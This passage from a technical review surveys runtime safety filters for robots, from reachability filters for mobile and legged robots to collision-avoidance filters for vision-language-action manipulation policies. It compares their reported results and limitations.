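Derajić's search, which replaces his grid solver, uses only extreme actions, such as full braking. To show why, he also trained networks on sequences drawn at random from the whole range of permitted actions. Such sequences seldom contain several seconds of full braking, so the search often fails to find an escape that exists. For the robot and the pedestrian, 37% of the states that the network trained on random sequences classified as unsafe were escapable, compared with 2.4% for the network trained on extreme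 actions. Of the states that the extreme-action network classified as safe, 0.2% led to a collision in simulation.

The search also needs a long enough time horizon. For a simulated underwater vehicle with 12 state variables, a horizon of 0.8 seconds was shorter than the vehicle's braking time, and 3.9% of the states that the network classified as safe led to a failure. With a horizon of 4 seconds, this share fell to about 1.2%.

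Derajić then tested the pedestrian network on a real delivery robot in ten trials, with one or two people deliberately crossing its path. The robot detected them with a laser scanner and a camera and ran all calculations on board. There were no collisions, but ten collision-free trials are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 31%, and Derajić did not run the robot without the filter for comparison.

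The network models pedestrians as walking in a constant direction, so it does not account for someone who suddenly turns towards the robot. An earlier version treated the pedestrian's turning as a bounded disturbance, which is more cautious. The filter can also exceed its limit at a penalty, so that it always has an action to send when a new person appears at close range. In one run shown in detail, the safety value briefly fell below zero as the pedestrians passed, but the robot did not touch anyone. Training had used radii 5 centimetres larger than the real ones for both the robot and the people.

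### Testing several fallback manoeuvres at once

Stopping is not always safe. Suppose a delivery robot is in a hospital corridor when a stretcher as wide as the corridor approaches at 3 metres per second. If the robot stops, it blocks the way, and if it reverses at 2.85 metres per second, the stretcher catches up. The robot has to move into a side room and wait until the stretcher has passed.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that tests a library of fallback policies in every control cycle. The filter simulates each policy i for a few seconds and records the lowest safety margin, Hᵢ. Policies with a positive Hᵢ remain candidates, and for each of them the filter uses Hᵢ as a control barrier function to determine the permitted actions.

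The filter selects, from a library of policies, the one that leaves the widest range of permitted actions. It then sends the robot the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed. The robot therefore only avoids actions that would make the fallback manoeuvre impossible, rather than carrying out the manoeuvre. The library also contains the task policy, so a cautious fallback policy does not cause an intervention when the robot's own plan is safe.

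The table below covers four simulated tests of 100 runs each. In one driving test, the robot had to clear the hospital corridor, and in the other it had to avoid obstacles on a patch of black ice. In the remaining two tests, a quadrotor flew among moving obstacles. A run failed if the robot collided, if the filter found no permitted action or, in the hospital test, if time ran out. The middle column shows a variant that used the same library but selected the policy requiring the smallest immediate correction.

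| | Best filter with one fallback policy | Library, smallest correction | Library, widest range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 86% failed | 99% failed | 14% failed |
| Motorway with black ice | 14% failed | 34% failed | 0% failed |
| Quadrotor in a warehouse | 68% failed | 82% failed | 0% failed |
| Quadrotor among 48 spheres | 1% failed | 16% failed | 0% failed |

The middle column gives the most informative comparison because Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which a fixed fallback policy was likely to become invalid. In the hospital, only the filters with a library could use the side rooms. The variant had the same options but still failed almost every time. Kim and colleagues explain that the smallest correction tends to keep the robot on its route until it has too little time or space to escape. In the last row, a filter with a single fallback policy failed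 only once, so a library is not always necessary.

The motorway test shows how much depends on knowing the friction. On the ice, the tyres had a quarter of their normal grip, which makes the braking distance about four times as long. In the simulation, the filter received the correct friction value as soon as the car reached the ice, but not before. A real car would first have to estimate it. When braking was the only fallback, at least 62% of the runs failed with every filter. The library also included lane changes to the left and right, one of which still worked when braking was no longer enough.

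Adding manoeuvres to the library helps if they fill gaps between the existing ones. If some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by 0.5 metres, any manoeuvre in the library that always stays less than 0.5 metres from it is also safe. When the library grew from four flight directions to 64, the failure rate in the warehouse fell from 8% of runs to zero, and the computing time rose from 13 to 23 milliseconds per cycle.

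The safety check covers only the simulated manoeuvre, which lasts 7.2 seconds in the hospital and 0.75 seconds for the quadrotor among the spheres. A lasting guarantee requires every fallback policy to end in a set of states where the robot can stay safe, as in model-predictive shielding. It also requires the dynamics and obstacles to keep matching the filter's assumptions. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the filter uses the one with the highest margin, without a guarantee that it is safe.

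Neither hardware test required the robot to perceive obstacles. In the first, a wheeled rover drove between random corners of a 4 by 3 metre area for three minutes while three people walked through it. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position. The rover's top speed was 0.8 metres per second, and its library held 50 policies. In the second, a quadrotor made two flights, one among 10 simulated moving spheres and one among 12, and reached all 11 of its waypoints each time. The filter received the spheres' exact positions and speeds. The flights show that a quadrotor's onboard computer can run the filter in about 32 milliseconds per cycle. Kim and colleagues report no hardware runs with another filter or without one, so the evidence that a library prevents failures comes from simulation.

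### Legged robots

A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so it needs a fallback policy that first moves its legs into a stable position. Earlier filters for legged robots relied on simplified models that are accurate only near a steady gait, so they could fail after a hard push. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) instead uses the manufacturer's full model of a four-legged robot, which has 36 state variables and 12 controlled joints.

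The failure set contains falls. The robot counts as safe once it reaches a stable stance, which another controller can then hold indefinitely. Let r(s) be a second margin that is nonnegative exactly when the robot is in such a stance. The safety recursion becomes

V(s) = min{ l(s), max{ r(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) } }.

The inner part is nonnegative if the robot is already in a stable stance or can still get to one. The outer minimum makes V negative if the robot falls on the way. The filter requires the robot to reach the stance within a fixed number of steps.

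Nguyen and colleagues train a safety policy and an adversary against each other in simulation, as in *ISAACS*. The adversary controls the disturbances, which can include pushes and differences between the simulator and the real robot. Before the robot executes each action from the task policy, the filter runs one simulation. The simulated robot takes the proposed action, and then the safety policy tries to bring it to a stable stance while the adversary tries to make it fall. If the safety policy fails, the filter sends the real robot the safety policy's action instead of the proposed one.

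Simulating a single match is faster than computing the region that *ISAACS* checks around the simulated path, and it causes fewer unnecessary interventions. But it is a weaker check, because it relies on the adversary having learned the worst disturbance. The method also assumes that the robot's estimate of its own state is accurate enough and that real disturbances stay within the limits set for training.

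The filter also worked on two real four-legged robots with different sensors, without further training. People tugged at the robots, and the robots walked over unmodeled terrain. Nguyen and colleagues report that the filter was more effective under these conditions than the alternatives they tested. This is stronger evidence than a simulation with the same adversary, because neither the tugs nor the terrain came from the training model.

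*MAGICS*, whose training method also produced the filter for the game between two four-legged robots, describes a similar test. A person pulled a Unitree Go2 from different angles and with varying force while it ran a switching filter meant to keep it upright. *MAGICS* reports that the robot withstood the pulls better with its filter than with one trained by *ISAACS*. Pulls by hand are hard to repeat exactly, so a small difference between the two filters would be hard to detect.

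A robot must stay safe after it reaches its target. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 has to cross a 25-centimetre gap, but its task policy only walks towards the far side. The filter changes the walking actions so that the robot can jump, land and stay upright. The margin is the lowest of three measures, based on the body's height above the ground, its tilt, and contact forces on parts other than the feet. In simulation, an adversary also pushed the body with up to 30 newtons of force.

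A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side without failing on the way often got it across, but the robot could still fall during or after the landing. The new filter also requires the robot to stay safe after landing, and it had a significantly higher success rate than both filters it was compared with. The researchers tested the jump in simulation and on a real Go2. The result depends on the landing being a valid fallback, just as the wheeled robots depend on being able to stop. The filter has to ensure that this fallback is available before the jump, because the robot cannot turn back in mid-air.

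## Applications to manipulation by vision-language-action policies

A robot arm has to touch some objects and avoid others, whereas a mobile robot can treat every object as an obstacle. To put a bowl on a plate, the arm must grasp the bowl and lower it onto the plate without knocking over a wine bottle in between. Which objects it may touch depends on the instruction and on how far the task has progressed. Once the arm has lifted the bowl, the bowl can hit things too. Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for an arm than for a wheeled robot. An arm that stops while holding a tilted bag may spill the contents, and fingers that stop moving may lose their grip.

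Most safety filters for VLA policies deal only with collisions. They correct the policy's commands without changing its weights. Researchers often test them on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks with an added obstacle. The obstacle is either near the object the arm must pick up or on the arm's path while carrying it. The tasks form four groups, and those in the Long group have several steps. All SafeLIBERO results below are for the policy π0.5.

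### Keeping the gripper away from an obstacle

The usual baseline is VLSA, a 2025 system whose filter is also called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle that the arm is most likely to hit, and a depth camera provides points on its surface. VLSA encloses these points in the smallest possible ellipsoid, models the gripper as a second ellipsoid, and keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

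Two ellipsoids don't overlap if a plane fits between them. Let n be a vector of length 1 that points from the obstacle towards the gripper. The gap along n is

h = n · (c_G − c_O) − r_G − r_O,

where c_G and c_O are the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, and r_G and r_O are how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre along n. If the centres are 20 centimetres apart and the ellipsoids extend 12 and 5 centimetres, h is 3 centimetres. The filter uses h as a control barrier function. If h may lose at most half its value per step, the next action can bring the gripper at most 1.5 centimetres closer.

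VLSA locates the obstacle only once, at the start of the run, because the vision-language model is too slow to run in every control cycle. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead obtains some of this information from the policy itself. π0.5 contains *attention heads*, components that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a computation. One of these heads consistently focuses on the object that the arm is about to approach. The filter adds up the attention on each object over recent steps and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects have no advantage. It treats the object with the highest score as the target and all others as obstacles. If no object scores clearly highest, it treats every object as an obstacle.

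Another network tracks the objects, and the filter moves their ellipsoids with them. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50-millisecond control cycle. For comparison, Park and colleagues built a filter that works like VLSA but receives the obstacle's true outline at the start. They also added a test in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. The figures are averages over the four groups of tasks.

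| | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at rest, no filter | 18% | 56% | 16% |
| Obstacle at rest, located once | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Obstacle at rest, attention-guided filter | 73% | 69% | 57% |
| Moving obstacle, no filter | 24% | 69% | 21% |
| Moving obstacle, located once | 29% | 64% | 26% |
| Moving obstacle, attention-guided filter | 73% | 69% | 56% |

When the obstacle stayed still, the attention-guided filter performed slightly worse than a filter that was given exactly what to avoid. When the obstacle moved, the filter using its old position performed hardly better than no filter. Both filters protect only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something.

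### Guarding more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and applies one constraint to each. The filter finds the obstacle the same way VLSA does, then follows it with optical flow, which tracks how small patches of the image shift between frames. The tracking takes about 3 milliseconds and runs every fifth control step. It moves the obstacle's ellipsoid but doesn't rotate or reshape it.

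Guarding the additional parts reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2% of runs when everything else stayed the same. In tests with six patterns of obstacle motion, including standing still, collisions occurred in 65.6% of runs without a filter, 35.7% with VLSA, and 27.3% with the new filter. The policy completed about as many tasks with the new filter (61.4%) as without one (62.9%).

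In one of these patterns, the obstacle moved 30 centimetres away from its starting point. With the filter, the robot collided in 22% of these runs, and in 18% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion. Better perception would therefore prevent only a small part of the remaining collisions. The rest may be partly because the filter only approximately predicts the motion of the wrist and forearm. The filter also sends the policy's original action if no action satisfies all the constraints.

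Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the filter on a real SO-101 arm, with a person moving the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about 1% of such experiments. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without.

### Correcting a plan while the policy generates it

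π0.5 starts each plan as random numbers and turns them into ten actions over ten rounds of refinement, a method called *flow matching*. VLSA waits for the finished plan and corrects one action at a time. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole plan after every round. Their filter adds up the planned movements to predict the gripper's next ten positions and calculates its gap to the obstacle at each. If a gap shrinks too quickly from one position to the next, the filter looks for the smallest change to the plan that prevents this. The next round of refinement starts from the corrected plan, so the policy can adapt the remaining actions to it.

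The filter measures a change by the sum of the squared shifts at each step, which favours early, gradual corrections. Suppose the gripper has to be 5 centimetres further to the left at the tenth position. Moving it there in a single step gives a sum of 5² = 25, while ten shifts of half a centimetre give 10 × 0.5² = 2.5.

On the Long tasks, the policy completed 76.8% of runs with this method and 43.8% with VLSA. English and colleagues suggest that VLSA's separate corrections push the policy further and further from situations it was trained on. Their filter receives the obstacle's position from the simulator, so the comparison isolates the effect of correcting plans only if VLSA had equally good information. Like VLSA, their filter protects only the gripper.

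### Covering the whole arm and the object it holds

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, don't fit ellipsoids. Cameras and laser scanners, or the simulator, provide a map that divides the workspace into occupied and free cells. The filter then computes a function h that is zero on every obstacle surface and satisfies *Poisson's equation* in the free space between them:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0.

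For example, in one dimension with f = −2, the solution between two walls a distance L apart is h = x(L − x). It is zero at both walls and increases away from the nearer wall to a peak in the middle. The distance to the nearest wall has the same properties, but its slope jumps in the middle. Because the slope of h is smooth, h can serve as a control barrier function for obstacles of any shape.

The filter protects the whole arm by placing sample points all over the arm's surface and applying a constraint at each one. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between the points, so that the surface between two points can't touch an obstacle. The robot removes the target object from the map to allow the grasp, and when the gripper picks the object up, the filter adds points around it.

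VLPSA combines a 3-centimetre grid for the workspace with a 1-centimetre grid for the area around the task. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds, whereas a fine grid over the whole workspace would take 262 milliseconds, which is too slow. On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without the points around the held object, the share was 76.7%.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that put a banana into a bowl. The arm avoided clutter that it had hit without the filter, and it completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. They report no failure rates for these demonstrations.

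### Comparing the SafeLIBERO results

Agarwal and Raghunathan ran VLSA themselves, as did Wilkinson and colleagues, so each study compares it with a new filter under the same conditions. English and colleagues do not say that they ran it, so part of the difference they report may come from different test conditions.

| Reported by | Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
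| English and colleagues | None | 18.7% | 50.9% | – |
| | VLSA | 77.9% | 68.1% | – |
| | Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | – |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | None | 16.6% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| | VLSA | 69.3% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| | Five ellipsoids with tracking | 73.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

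VLSA avoided collisions in 69% to 78% of runs, depending on the study. The studies differ in how the filter identified the obstacle and in what counted as a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan, for example, count any run in which the obstacle moves by more than 1 millimetre, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts in which the visible shapes of the objects do not touch. A difference of a few percentage points between filters from different studies is therefore weak evidence that one filter is better.

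VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA in the same test, but it did not complete more tasks safely. With VLPSA, 39% of runs avoided a collision but failed the task, compared with 19% for VLSA and 5% without a filter. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that the policy sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

### What a distance constraint leaves out

These five filters keep distances, or a function with the same zero boundary, from shrinking too fast. None of them computes the states from which a collision is unavoidable. This would not work for a car, because its brakes cannot change its speed at once, but the filters for arms assume that the arm carries out a commanded velocity immediately. An arm that can stop at once is safe next to a stationary obstacle as long as the two aren't touching, so the failure set and the unsafe set are almost the same.

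This simplification fails when the obstacle moves. Suppose a person's hand approaches the arm at 1 metre per second from 20 centimetres away, and the arm can retreat at only half that speed. The distance is still positive, but if the hand keeps moving, it will hit the arm after 0.4 seconds. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast obstacle can require a velocity beyond the arm's limits. An arm can also get stuck between obstacles or at its joint limits. A safety value function would cover such cases, but it would have to account for the motion of the arm and every relevant object.

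### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

A filter could also simulate several plans and choose a safe one. VLA policies make this easy because they can produce a different plan each time they are run. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested how much this can achieve with a perfect model, an exact copy of the simulator the robot was running in.

The filter simulates the policy's first plan for half a second. If the plan breaks a safety rule, the filter simulates 15 other plans and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions, lifting the gripper and lifting it away from the nearest object that is not part of the task. A run counts as unsafe if the arm hits itself, moves an object that is not part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, applies more than 200 newtons of force or tilts a carried object too far.

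The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across three policies on LIBERO, the benchmark SafeLIBERO is based on, and on a more varied version of LIBERO. For π0.5 on a set of longer tasks, safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while successful runs fell from 88% to 83%.

Bolla then added random errors to the object positions that the filter received. A typical error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on tasks with varying object layouts. It removed 34% on the longer tasks, but this loss could not be distinguished from zero. Part of the loss arose because the errors made an object appear to have already moved more than 5 millimetres, so the filter could not detect a new violation.

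In a separate test on recorded situations, a position error of 2.4 millimetres barely affected how well the filter recognised unsafe plans, with a ROC-AUC of 95 (guessing gives 50). But when the filter had to replace an unsafe plan, its choice was safe in only 61% of cases, compared with 100% with exact positions and 28% for a random choice. This is probably because a plan that drives straight through a cup looks unsafe even if the cup's position is slightly wrong, whereas an error of a few millimetres can change which of two plans that pass close to the cup looks safer.

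The typical error can also be misleading. One network estimated the positions of most objects from images to within 0.6 millimetres, but its largest errors were much bigger. Its estimates preserved 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than positions with random errors of about the same typical size.

Even without added errors, learned models were worse at choosing between plans than at detecting rule violations. Bolla trained five networks to predict whether a plan would break a rule, and they reached a ROC-AUC of 78 to 86 across all situations. A sixth network that saw only the current state also reached 86. When comparing the 16 plans for a single situation, the five networks that saw the plan scored 55 to 56, barely better than guessing.

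Suppose, for example, that 12 of 16 plans are unsafe in a crowded scene and 1 of 16 is unsafe in an empty one. A network gives every plan in the crowded scene a high score and every plan in the empty scene a low score.

| Unsafe plan from | Safe plan from | Number of pairs | Unsafe plan has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scene | Empty scene | 12 × 15 = 180 | Yes |
| Crowded scene | Crowded scene | 12 × 4 = 48 | Tie |
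| Empty scene | Empty scene | 1 × 15 = 15 | Tie |
| Empty scene | Crowded scene | 1 × 4 = 4 | No |

The network ranks 211.5 of 247 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for a ROC-AUC of 0.86. However, it cannot distinguish between plans for the same scene, so it can raise an alarm but cannot help choose the next action. In reachability terms, it has learned something like V(s), but choosing an action requires Q(s, a).

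The training data probably contributed to the problem. Only 1,641 of 46,202 training situations had both safe and unsafe plans, and a network can learn to choose between them only from these situations. Models that predict the future did no better. One was a world model of the same type as in the sweets-bag experiment, and it ranked plans no better than chance. This is consistent with the spill results, because recognising that a sharp upward pull is dangerous is easier than ranking 16 similar plans by whether they move an object 5 millimetres.

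Ranking was also less important than the paper's title suggests. In more than 40% of the situations where π0.5's first plan was unsafe, none of 64 plans was safe. A filter that tried only the two fallback motions, not the policy's other plans, came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on the two sets of tasks. It still needed the exact simulator to compare these motions with the policy's plan, and no real robot has an exact copy of its surroundings. The full filter was also too slow. When the first plan was unsafe, it took 5 to 8 seconds on average, but it had only a quarter of a second.

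### Battery terminals

Some failures don't involve a collision at all. If a robot carries a metal object over a charged battery, the object can cause a short circuit by bridging the two terminals, while being close to only one of them is harmless. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, study this case in simulation with OpenVLA, another VLA policy. If d₁ and d₂ are the object's distances to the terminals, the margin function is

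l = max{d₁, d₂} − 20 mm.

The safety margin is negative only if the object is less than 20 millimetres from both terminals. An ordinary collision filter would use the smaller distance instead, and so keep the object away from each terminal separately. In two thirds of the dangerous events in one set of tests, the object touched nothing, so a contact sensor would have missed them.

The exact rule and the ordinary rule performed almost equally well once Cao and colleagues had adjusted the safety distance for each, although one would expect the exact rule to interfere less with the task. The object always approached one terminal before it reached the other, so the ordinary rule stopped the same dangerous runs. With both distances set to 5 millimetres, the exact rule had seemed far worse, with danger in 31% of runs compared with 8% for the ordinary rule.

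The action that replaced a rejected command mattered much more. The following results use the exact rule with a safety distance of 20 millimetres.

| Response to a rejected action | Task completed | Dangerous runs | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | – |
| Hold still | 15% | 4% | 21% |
| Retreat | 43% | 2% | 2% |
| Smallest correction found | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| First acceptable action from a list | 50% | 22% | 4% |

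Holding still was safe but usually prevented the task. The filter rejected ten times as many actions as with retreating, evidently because the policy kept proposing unacceptable ones. The smallest correction interfered less with the task but was less safe, because it kept the object close to the edge of the forbidden region, where small deviations can create danger. The usual justification for minimal corrections does not account for this disadvantage. However, the comparison used only one safety distance for each rule, and a larger distance might have made the smallest correction safer, as it did for the exact rule.

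The filter also needs the size of the object the arm is carrying. With the ordinary rule, typical errors of 10 millimetres in this size raised the share of dangerous runs from 2% to 12%. Typical errors of 20 millimetres in the positions of the terminals raised it to only 9%. If the robot underestimates the object's size, it overestimates both distances at once, whereas separate position errors can partly cancel out. Apart from these errors, the experiments used exact simulated geometry, and they included no electrical model.

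### Objects dropped from a robot hand

A robot hand that turns an object between its fingers has to keep moving them to maintain its grip. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a 16-joint hand to move objects such as a light bulb and a wineglass to a given position and orientation. The task policy comes from reinforcement learning and is not a VLA policy, but the safety problem is the same for any policy that controls such a hand. Their margin function is

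l = 0.3 m − distance between object and hand.

All the target positions are within about 0.2 metres of the hand, so a negative margin means the object has fallen. The filter has to act before the margin gets small, because by then the hand has almost certainly lost the object, even though the margin is still positive. An object that slips from the fingertips at 0.2 metres falls the remaining 10 centimetres in about 0.14 seconds, or three control steps.

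A reachability filter would learn a value function from this margin and use it to switch to a fallback policy or search for an acceptable action. Chuang and colleagues instead train a network that adds a correction directly to the task policy's action, which avoids the search. A single weight sets the correction's strength, so users can make the hand more or less cautious without retraining.

Tests on a real hand lasted 13.3 hours and covered 4,800 targets, four objects and six wrist orientations. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 but also lowered the share of targets reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split this uneven would occur in about 1% of such tests. With only a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. The evidence is unusually extensive for a filter on real hardware,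 though each object needed its own policy and filter.

### Uncertain mass and friction

A camera can show where a box is, but not how heavy or slippery it is. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, propose a check for this case. At each point where the gripper touches the box, they calculate

risk = friction force / (μ × normal force),

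where μ is the friction coefficient and the normal force is how hard the gripper presses. At 1, the box starts to slip. Suppose two fingers each press with 5 newtons on a box of 0.25 kilograms, and μ is 0.5. The fingers can hold 5 newtons and the box weighs about 2.5, so the risk is about 0.5. If the box is twice as heavy or half as rough as expected, the risk rises to almost 1.

Simulating the whole plan for every combination of mass and friction would take too long, so the method simulates it once with the most likely values and finds the moments of highest risk. It then repeats only those moments with other values. Johansson and colleagues used 48 values each for mass and friction, or 2,304 combinations, and examined two high-risk moments. For a 400-step plan, this requires about 5,000 simulated steps instead of more than 900,000.

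If the average risk at a critical moment is too high, the robot can first try a harmless action, such as a probing movement, to learn more about the box. If it doesn't, a fallback policy that the designer has to supply takes over. The check ignores slipping while a gripper is making contact or handing the box over, because some slipping is necessary then.

In the simulated example, an imitation-learned policy controls one arm as it passes a box to another. Two features of the method could make it too optimistic. First, it averages risk, and the average can be low even when there is a small chance that a drop is certain. For example, a 10% chance of a risk of 1 and a 90% chance of a risk of 0.3 give an average of only 0.37. Second, it starts each repeated moment from the state that the most likely values produced, although a heavier box might already have slipped by then.
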